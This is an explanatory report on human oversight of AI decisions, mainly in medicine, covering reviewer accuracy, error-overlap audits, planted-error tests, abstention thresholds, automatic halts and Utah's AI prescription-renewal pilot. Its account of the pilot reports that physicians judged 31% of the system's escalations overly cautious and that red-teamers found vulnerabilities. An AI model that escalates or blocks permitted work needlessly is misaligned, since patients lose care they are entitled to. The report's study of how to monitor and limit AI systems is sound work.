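**error rate × share of wrong outputs corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of right outputs overturned**

If a reviewer corrects 75% of wrong outputs and overturns 2% of right ones, she removes as many errors as she adds when the system is wrong in about 2.6% of cases. If the system is wrong less often than that, she adds more errors than she removes. An institution that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will not notice this, so it also needs to know how often they wrongly overrule the system.

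### Can reviewers lose the skill they need?

Doctors learn to spot mistakes partly by doing the task themselves, so they may become worse at it if a machine does most of the work. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy. Software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, during the examination. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

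In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study cannot establish that the doctors lost skill. The patients examined later may have differed from those examined earlier, or something else may have changed. The association remained after adjustment for known differences, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded ones. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last. Nobody has shown a comparable loss among doctors who review language models' answers, which is a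 different task from watching a screen for growths.

The finding is still a good reason to keep measuring how staff perform without the system. A hospital needs that skill when the software fails and when a reviewer has to recognise that the software is wrong. Sánchez proposes regular audits, but concedes that nobody knows how often to run them or how large a decline they could detect.

### When does a second checker help?

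A reviewer can catch an AI error only if she would not make the same mistake herself, and even independent checkers can easily make the same mistakes. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written independently and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with nothing else in common tend to fail on them.

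The evidence is mixed on whether doctors and AI make the same errors. In a study of 2,133 written cases, physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. This favours pairing a model with a person over pairing it with another model. In breast screening, however, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. The overlap in errors depends on the task, the patients, the staff and the version of the model, so Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure it on its own cases before adopting a system.

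In their *paired-error audit*, a clinician records her diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model then receives the same information. Assessors compare both answers with a reference standard chosen in advance, and sort the cases into four groups. For the hypothetical 1,000 cases that illustrated substitution risk, the groups are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
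|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), or about 7 cases. In the audit, both are wrong in 15 cases (*shared errors*), 2.1 times as many.

In the table, the model is wrong in 75 cases, and the clinician's own judgement is right in 60 of them. Even a reviewer who never defers to the model would therefore catch only about 80% of its errors, unless its output prompts her to look harder or she obtains more information. If her errors were independent of the model's, she would catch about 90%. Automation bias further reduces the share she catches.

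Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if shared errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. The hypothetical system would fail this test because even the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.9%, is above the 0.86% limit. But this ratio is a poor guide to whether a system is useful. A better model might be wrong in only 5 of the 1,000 cases, all of which the clinician also gets wrong. It would have more than ten times as many shared errors as expected, yet it could correct 90 of the clinician's 95 mistakes. The ratio measures how misleading it would be to multiply the two error rates. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system should look at the number of shared errors and how much harm they do.

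Shared errors are rare, so the audit needs many cases. If errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would find about 7 shared errors on average, but the hospital would have to find 2 or fewer to be confident that the true rate is below the limit. By the researchers' calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of this size and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. If assessors need ten minutes for each case, 20,000 cases would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. For serious harms that occur in 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 cases would contain only about ten examples.

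Hospitals would also need a new audit after each important update to the model. They could share the work by pooling cases, but the pooled result might not hold for any one hospital's patients and staff. The proposal is untested, and Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit that compares unaided clinicians and a fixed language model in this way on a hospital's own cases. A smaller audit could still reveal a very large overlap, or a group of patients for whom both checkers often fail.

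### Making review more independent

The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to record her judgement before she sees the output. The hospital can then see how she performs alone and when she changes her mind. She may still abandon a right answer, as the CORA study of dermatology advice showed. Answering first also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute and a half per case among participants who followed the instructions. For a doctor with 40 such cases a day, that would come to about an hour.

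Answering first can also reduce accuracy when the model is better than the doctor. In the same trial, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the researchers had not planted errors in the AI's advice, so deferring to it helped scores more than it would have in a test with many wrong answers. A hospital has more reason to accept the extra minutes where a wrong answer could kill than where a mistake is easy to reverse.

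Once the hospital has recorded both answers, it can send the cases where they differ to a second clinician. In the hypothetical audit, the clinician and the model disagree on 140 of the 1,000 cases, with one right and the other wrong. If the second clinician chooses correctly in 80% of these, 28 errors remain, plus the 15 shared ones, for a total of 43. The clinician alone makes 95 errors and the model alone makes 75. To beat the model, the second clinician has to choose correctly in more than 57% of disagreements. She should not know which answer came from the model. She will rarely see the shared errors, because matching answers do not prompt a review.

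A warning signal can show reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its answers. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each answer, based on the average judgement of three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

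This is the most encouraging result so far for a remedy, though the range of plausible benefits is wide. Physicians saw the two cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they may be prone to make themselves. If all three models make the same mistake, the reviewer will see a green light next to a wrong answer.

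Telling reviewers to check the evidence does not reliably help them catch errors. Recchia and colleagues asked people without specialist knowledge to judge answers from a version of GPT-4. After researching the answers online, participants became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, some participants first read arguments for both possible answers to each question. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. Reviewing a specialist's work usually takes a specialist, and a public agency cannot make up for its clerks' lack of expertise by telling them to search the web.

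### Measuring vigilance and limiting workload

An institution can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. Airport security does something similar with software called *threat image projection*, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A clinic could mix invented prescription renewals with real ones, as long as it removes every planted case before a pharmacy can act on it. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%.

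The test result is informative only if the planted errors are as plausible as natural ones. Planted errors also make mistakes more common, which may keep reviewers alert but could raise their measured performance above its usual level. A clinic should tell its staff about the tests and use the results to fix the process before it considers blaming anyone.

Planted errors also help an institution interpret the rate at which reviewers overrule the system. Sánchez suggests studying this rate but warns that it is ambiguous. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the system is accurate and the cases are easy. A high rate may reflect careful reading, or fatigue from too many alerts. If reviewers overrule only 1% of outputs but catch 90% of realistic planted errors, the low rate is probably a good sign.

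Even an able reviewer needs enough time. American laboratory rules allow a technician to examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves almost five minutes for each. The laboratory must also set her personal limit based on her accuracy. An AI system can produce more than its reviewers can read. A physician who has six hours for reviews and needs three minutes for each renewal can check 120. If the clinic sends her 600, she has 36 seconds for each. The clinic then has to hire more reviewers, process fewer renewals, or admit that most renewals go out without a proper check.

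### When is review only nominal?

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by an algorithm over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files in that time, so their review did not protect patients from the algorithm's errors.

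Review can also fail when the reviewer has plenty of time. A physician who sees only the dispensing record will approve renewing a drug that was stopped, however carefully she reads. Other faults appear only across many patients. A clinician who sees alerts one at a time cannot tell how often the system is wrong overall or whether it treats one group worse than another. Somebody has to examine results from many patients together, which Gaube and colleagues assign to a separate layer of oversight.

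A reviewer also needs the authority to reject an output. Even if she is allowed to, rejecting it may require her manager's approval, make her miss her daily target, or involve writing a long justification that she wouldn't need for accepting it. A hospital can change all of these conditions. Amoei and colleagues also want named people who can pause the whole system, because correcting one output does not prevent the next error. Uncertainty about whether the law would blame a clinician for overruling a correct system, or for following a wrong one, may also affect her decisions.

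Human review before an AI system acts adds safety when a competent reviewer has information the system lacked or makes different mistakes, has time to use her judgement, and can act on it. The institution also needs evidence that she prevents more harm than she causes. Until it has that evidence, it should not assume in its safety calculations that review will catch a large share of the errors. If it knows that reviewers have only a few seconds per case or cannot reject the system's decisions, it should assume that every error gets through and limit what the system may do accordingly.

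## How can deployment be limited so that mistakes stay small?

Some errors will get past even good reviewers. An institution can keep the damage small by restricting what the system may decide, how many cases it handles and how long it can keep running after something goes wrong. The institution can set these limits without understanding the model, but no single limit contains every kind of error, so it usually needs several.

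### Narrow tasks, small amounts and delays

The simplest limit is a list of tasks the system may do. This is safer than a list of forbidden tasks because the system must refuse anything that nobody anticipated. Utah's contract with Doctronic, for example, allows the AI to renew prescriptions for only the 192 drugs listed in an appendix, so it cannot renew a drug that comes onto the market next year until somebody adds that drug to the list.

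Such a list sorts drugs without accounting for differences between patients. It includes metformin, a common diabetes drug that is safe for most people but can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys are failing. It also includes chlorthalidone, so it would not have protected the woman whose hospital doctor had stopped that drug. A clinic can add conditions about the patient, such as a recent kidney test, but the system can apply them only if it has the data.

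A cap limits how much a system can do, rather than which kinds of decisions it can make. If a clinic lets its system approve up to 100 prescription renewals a day and 1% of them are wrong, at most about 7 wrong renewals go out in a week, however many patients apply. But capping the number of renewals does not make any single error less serious, and one wrong renewal of a blood thinner can kill. A cap on the amount of money in each decision also needs a cap on the total. A lender that limits its system to €5,000 per loan can still lose €5 million if a fault makes the system approve a thousand bad loans.

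Delays make a decision easier to reverse. A bank can hold an unusual transfer overnight, and a benefits agency can warn a claimant two weeks before it stops her payments. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to check for mistakes, and the person affected is often best placed to find them. A message telling the woman that her chlorthalidone was about to be renewed might have been enough to catch the mistake, unless low sodium had already left her too confused to read it. Waiting also harms patients who have run out of pills.

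### When should the system refuse to decide?

*Abstention* is a system's refusal to decide a case it is unsure of. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The institution ranks the cases by the system's uncertainty and finds that the least certain 2,000 contain 140 of the errors. If the institution sends those 2,000 to people, the system decides the other 8,000 and gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 0.75%.

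Escalating uncertain cases works only if the system is more likely to be wrong when it is uncertain. If uncertainty and error are unrelated, the 2,000 escalated cases will contain about 40 errors, and the system will make about 160 errors in the other 8,000. Its error rate on the cases it decides will still be 2%, even though the institution has paid for 2,000 reviews.

People now decide the 2,000 cases in which the system would have made 140 errors, and they may find those cases hard too. If they get 5% wrong, they make 100 errors, and the total falls from 200 to 160 instead of to 60. If they get more than 7% wrong, they make more errors than the system would have. At three minutes a case, the reviews take 100 hours. Because the system would have been right in 1,860 of the 2,000 cases, reviewers who see its answers may get used to agreeing with it.

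How many cases to escalate depends on the cost of a review and the cost of an error. In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. If the reviewer always gets the case right, the machine should pass it on when:

**chance that the machine is wrong > cost of a review ÷ cost of an error**

If a review costs $10 and a wrong prescription renewal does $2,000 of harm on average, the system should escalate every case with more than a 0.5% chance of error. For a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal might do $50,000 of harm on average, the threshold falls to 0.02%. Few systems can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so it may be simpler to escalate every case for the most dangerous drugs.

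Abstention does little about errors that come from bad inputs. An outdated prescription looks like any other, so nothing about it would lower the system's certainty. An institution can test abstention by sorting past cases into bands by how certain the system was and counting the errors in each. If the most certain band contains many serious errors, escalating uncertain cases will not catch them. The institution has to repeat the count after every update, because a new model may be uncertain about different things.

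### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Escalation takes minutes or hours, which is too slow for some systems. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. The software did not use AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructed the events in a 2013 order against the firm.

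Knight had updated the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so on the eighth server the new orders activated it. Power Peg broke a large order into many small ones and should have stopped once it had filled the large one. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg, so the function kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

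In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. The firm's main tool for monitoring its positions depended on a person watching the screen. When staff did respond, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then activated Power Peg too.

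The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, even a very capable manager who needed ten minutes to notice the problem, understand it and get permission to stop trading would have cost the firm about $100 million. A halt has to be automatic when errors accumulate faster than people can decide to stop.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached an exchange. The checks had to block any order that would take the customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, or whose price or size looked wrong. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The account ended up holding several billion dollars' worth of positions, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case. Power Peg's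 orders looked normal on their own, so checks on single orders would have let most of them through, but a working limit on the running total would have stopped them early.

Unlike a bank, which can measure its exposure within a fraction of a second, a clinic cannot measure injuries as they happen, so it has to use a substitute, such as the share of renewals that physicians question. Suppose that physicians normally question 9% of renewals, and that the clinic halts the system if they question 20 or more in a batch of 100. Chance alone would trigger a halt in about one batch in 1,800. If a faulty update raised the share to 30%, the next full batch would trigger a halt about 99% of the time. But if physicians read the renewals only once a month, a month's worth of bad renewals could go out before the halt.

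### Something to go back to

After a halt, the institution needs another way to do the work. One option is *rollback*, which means returning to the last version that worked. Rollback corrects future decisions but can't undo past ones, such as pills already given to patients, so the institution also needs a record of everyone the faulty version affected. Knight's attempt to undo its update shows why staff should rehearse a rollback. If a vendor runs the model on its own computers, the contract must guarantee that the old version stays available. Rollback does not fix a fault that both versions share, such as reliance on an incomplete record.

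A simpler system that people understand can serve as a fallback. The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design, called Simplex, in 2001. A complicated controller runs a machine while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. The simple controller takes over when the machine gets close to a state it could not recover from. Somebody has to define those states, and the system has to measure how close it is to them, which is much easier for the speed of a motor than for the condition of a patient.

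Utah already has a simple fallback for prescriptions. A pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, covering 30 days or the quantity last dispensed (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026, memorandum on the pilot). If the AI system halts on a Friday evening, most patients can still get their pills. But the pharmacist may be relying on the same incomplete record, so the fallback does not protect against an outdated prescription.

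A hospital that uses one model for renewals, triage and discharge letters can lose all three at once. It can keep a second supplier ready, or enough trained staff to do the urgent work by hand. A second supplier protects well against an outage or sudden withdrawal of the first model, but less well against wrong answers, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Utah's prescription pilot

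The Doctronic pilot combines several of these limits. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive such rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI. This is called a *regulatory sandbox*. In the contract the office published, the state's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, or to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals. Federal law still applies, injured patients can still sue, and the office may end the agreement at any time for any reason.

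To renew a drug, a patient proves her identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The system compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It must escalate the case if the information conflicts, such as when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a price of $4 per renewal.

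According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the list of eligible drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Outside clinicians had several more drugs removed before the launch. The monitoring exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the office proposed in the same memorandum to require current laboratory results for three listed drugs that reduce clotting (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) and a blood test for chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

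These proposals weaken one of the office's own arguments. Critics wanted Doctronic to read each patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. The office replied that this would improve safety only modestly, because the drugs for which the record matters most were already off the list. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, but let them refuse both. A strict requirement would have excluded some of the patients the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But if several drugs on the list need recent blood tests, access to records would improve safety more than the office claimed.

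### What can 250 patients show?

Utah uses three phases of *staged autonomy*, in which the system may act with less human review as evidence of its safety accumulates. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the system sends renewals itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review only a sample.

Accounts of the threshold for leaving phase one differ. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's statement that physicians will check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The contract requires checks for only the first 250 patients in total, followed by 1,000 patients in phase two and 5–10% of renewals each month in phase three. The company's version is much stricter. If its categories are the contract's nine drug classes, physicians would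 check 2,250 renewals before the last class left phase one.

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error are still compatible with a serious-error rate of about 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year. At a 1.2% error rate, 20,000 renewals would include about 240 serious errors, though the true rate may be far lower.

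Requiring 250 error-free cases in each drug class, rather than 250 overall, matters most for the dangerous drugs. If blood thinners make up 5% of renewals, the first 250 patients will include about 12 who take one. Even if all 12 renewals are error-free, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. With 250 error-free cases in each class, the limit would be 1.2% for blood thinners too.

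The contract also sets no score that the system must reach in phase one, though it lists measures to track, such as how often the physician agrees with the AI. The state has said that the system must show consistent safety before phase two begins, which leaves officials to decide after phase one what counts as consistent.

Monthly sampling in phase three would find rare errors slowly. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals a month and two of them are seriously wrong. Reviewers reading a 10% sample would find an error about every five months, after the system had made about ten. They could do better with the same effort by concentrating on the drugs that do the most damage. If 100 of the 2,000 renewals are for blood thinners, reviewers could read all of those and 5% of the rest, for a total of 195 instead of 200.

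Reviewing ordinary cases does not show what happens when somebody tries to trick the system, so an outside firm tested it by *red teaming*, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. In its status note, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that the testers had found potential vulnerabilities. It judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and it pointed to hard stops that prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. Those stops do not depend on the model's judgement, but they would not prevent someone from lying to obtain a permitted drug that is dangerous for them.

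### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of the pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

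Some reports give 97% agreement on renewals instead of 91%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* makes clear that both figures come from the state's data sheet. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one physician thought renewal was appropriate. The 91% is the better measure of agreement, because a second review of only the questioned cases can raise the figure but never lower it. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved.

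The results are a rough test of whether the system escalates the right cases. Of 1,000 requests, it would recommend 720 for renewal, and physicians would question about 65 of those. It would escalate the other 280, and physicians would agree that about 193 needed their attention. Physicians would therefore see a reason to review about 258 requests, and the system would escalate three-quarters of them. That share is close to the one in the earlier example, where the escalated cases contained 70% of the errors.

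This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the AI was accurate. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and they reviewed the information the AI had gathered, so an outdated record could mislead both. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review, which will be more informative if reviewers obtain the patients' hospital records for at least some cases.

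The severity of the disagreements matters as well as their number. About three months into the pilot, the office reported that Doctronic's analyses had rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

These results also show how little could be learned about renewals from the company's earlier evidence. Before the launch, Doctronic had promoted its AI's 99.2% agreement with clinicians on treatment plans, a figure from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months, so the 99.2% figure did not measure accuracy on renewals.

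### The call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They raised medical objections and complained that nobody had consulted them. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". When board members asked about doctors who did not want to take part, the AI office's director, Zach Boyd, answered that physicians could not opt out because the choice belonged to the patient.

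The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of the licensing division wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot. They invited the board to examine the data with them, but objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The board later did so by unanimous vote, according to minutes published by the State of Utah.

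The state's reply is a reasonable defence of phase one. If the physicians do their job, a patient is probably at no more risk than at an ordinary refill clinic. But in phase two a wrong renewal could reach a patient before any physician had seen it, and the reply does not show that this phase would be safe. The board could have asked the state to continue phase one and publish the conditions for leaving it. That would have addressed the main danger without stopping the collection of evidence.

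Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that he saw flaws in how Doctronic collects data and that the pilot could harm patients without producing much useful evidence. He would suspend and redesign it. Aaron also complained that the pilot had avoided both of the usual legal checks, since Utah had waived its own rules and the federal Food and Drug Administration had taken a hands-off approach.

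Michelle Mello of Stanford had raised other concerns in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford's online summary of the article, notes that there was little evidence about the system's performance before the launch and no plan for independent evaluation afterwards. The state's independent review now answers part of that criticism. Mello also found it unclear who would be accountable if a wrong renewal injured a patient. The state contract does not require the malpractice insurance that Doctronic says it has. The company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the AI office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the limit to renewals.

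Her other worry was "scope creep". Once an institution has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny that the original version received. Doctronic's founders have spoken of adding injectable drugs and prescribing antibiotics, and one of them told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would in effect be a different system, and the agreement rates from the first five months would no longer describe it.

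### The case for easier renewals

Utah has a serious shortage of doctors. Doctronic noted in its proposal to the state that all but five counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of their area. A patient who cannot get an appointment may go without her blood-pressure pills. The AI office cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed with about 125,000 American deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. A $4 renewal within half an hour is a real benefit to someone in a remote town whose prescription has run out.

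The national estimate does not measure how many of those deaths an AI service would prevent. People also stop taking medicines because they forget, dislike the side effects or cannot afford them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty obtaining prescriptions, but that figure includes cost. Three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

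How much patients gain from Doctronic's renewals depends largely on what they would have done otherwise. A patient who would have run out of pills gains a great deal, but one who would have gone to her doctor may lose a check-up, because physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in. The contract reduces this loss by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. Doctronic could ask every patient what she would have done without the service. If most would have seen a doctor within the week, the benefit would be mainly convenience, and the state should accept less risk for it.

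### From renewals to new prescriptions

In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). About a month later, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The most recent account, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), reported in early November that the state had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list. It mentions no move to phase two. The parties signed the 12-month contract in October 2025 and may extend it once, by up to another 12 months.

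Meanwhile, Utah has allowed AI to do more. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three further pilots that the state announced in October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems. Nolla Health's system goes beyond renewals by choosing and prescribing acne treatments.

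Nolla's staged autonomy follows the same pattern as Doctronic's, with fewer cases:

| | Doctronic, under its contract | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192, including blood thinners | 8 acne medicines applied to the skin |
| Physician checks before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |
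| Highest error rate compatible with a clean first stage | 1.2% | 3% |
| Highest error rate compatible with two clean stages | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Fewer checks are defensible here because the most likely side effects of these medicines are redness, dryness and peeling. Prescribing an unsuitable acne cream in 3% of cases would do far less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner in 1.2%. The same 100 cases would be far too few if Nolla later wanted to prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

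The state also seems to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will also take part. The permission requirement would protect patients better if, before the first results came in, regulators published the maximum acceptable error rate and the number of cases needed to show that a system meets it.

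## How do medicine, aviation and banking authorise systems they cannot fully inspect?

Utah's officials had to invent a procedure for permitting an AI system to prescribe. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and banks have had decades to develop theirs, and they often deal with products that nobody fully understands. In each sector, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, which uses the permission covers, and whether the permission still holds after the product changes.

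### Drugs earn permission in stages

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with clinical trials. It usually starts with 20 to 100 people to find a tolerable dose. Next it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and then to between 300 and 3,000 to confirm the benefit and look for side effects. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs get past the first phase, 33% of those get past the second, and 25–30% of those get past the third. So 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Companies drop some of the others for commercial reasons, but many looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients.

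The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition and dose. To market it for another disease, the company needs new evidence, although doctors may prescribe it for that disease anyway. Large trials also miss rare harms. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 5,000 has about a 55% chance of not appearing among 3,000 patients, so the FDA continues to collect evidence after approval and can demand further studies.

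### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The FDA treats much of the software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device, and it requires more evidence for riskier devices. The riskiest need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials. New kinds of devices with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which requires only substantial equivalence to an existing product.

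In 2018, the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care clinics. It correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. The FDA permitted its use only with a particular camera, and only for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease. These limits are part of its *intended use*, which is the task, users and population for which the maker tested it and the FDA authorised it. A clinic that used IDx-DR to detect glaucoma would have no evidence that it worked.

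A device cleared through the 510(k) route may be several comparisons removed from any trial, because the older product it was compared with may have entered the market by comparison with a still older one. In 2023, Urs Muehlematter and his colleagues traced these chains and found that more than a third of the AI devices had relied on comparison with a product that did not use AI. Such a comparison can show that two products do the same job, but the AI product may fail on different patients.

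### How much evidence did the devices have?

The FDA publishes a summary of each authorisation, and several research teams have used these summaries to assess the evidence behind them. For *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and his co-authors read the summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Manufacturers had tested 126 of the devices, including all 54 that the researchers classed as high-risk, only on existing data, so their studies could not show how clinicians would respond to the output. For 93 of the 130, the summaries mentioned no testing at more than one site.

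Later reviews covered more devices and found similar gaps. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, or 43%. Only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* found that 56% of 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study, while the summaries for another 24% stated that the makers had done none. The reviews used different definitions, so their figures do not show a trend.

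The makers may have given the FDA confidential data that these researchers could not see. Some products, such as software that only measures the volume of an organ, also need no randomised trial. But a hospital choosing between products cannot rely on evidence it has never seen. It can ask the vendor for the full test results. It should treat authorisation as permission to sell the product, which may leave it largely unclear how accurate the product will be at that hospital.

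### Changes agreed in advance

A maker that significantly changes its medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This suits a new hip implant better than software that its developer could improve every month. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed *predetermined change control plans*, in which the maker describes future changes and the FDA approves them along with the device. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has to list the intended changes, explain how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assess their risks. The maker does not need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr.

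In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of intensive care software that analyses patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more unstable patients. If a retrained version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it under the plan. If the maker then discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, that update needs a new application, because staff would now act on a prediction about a patient who is still stable, and nobody has agreed how to test it.

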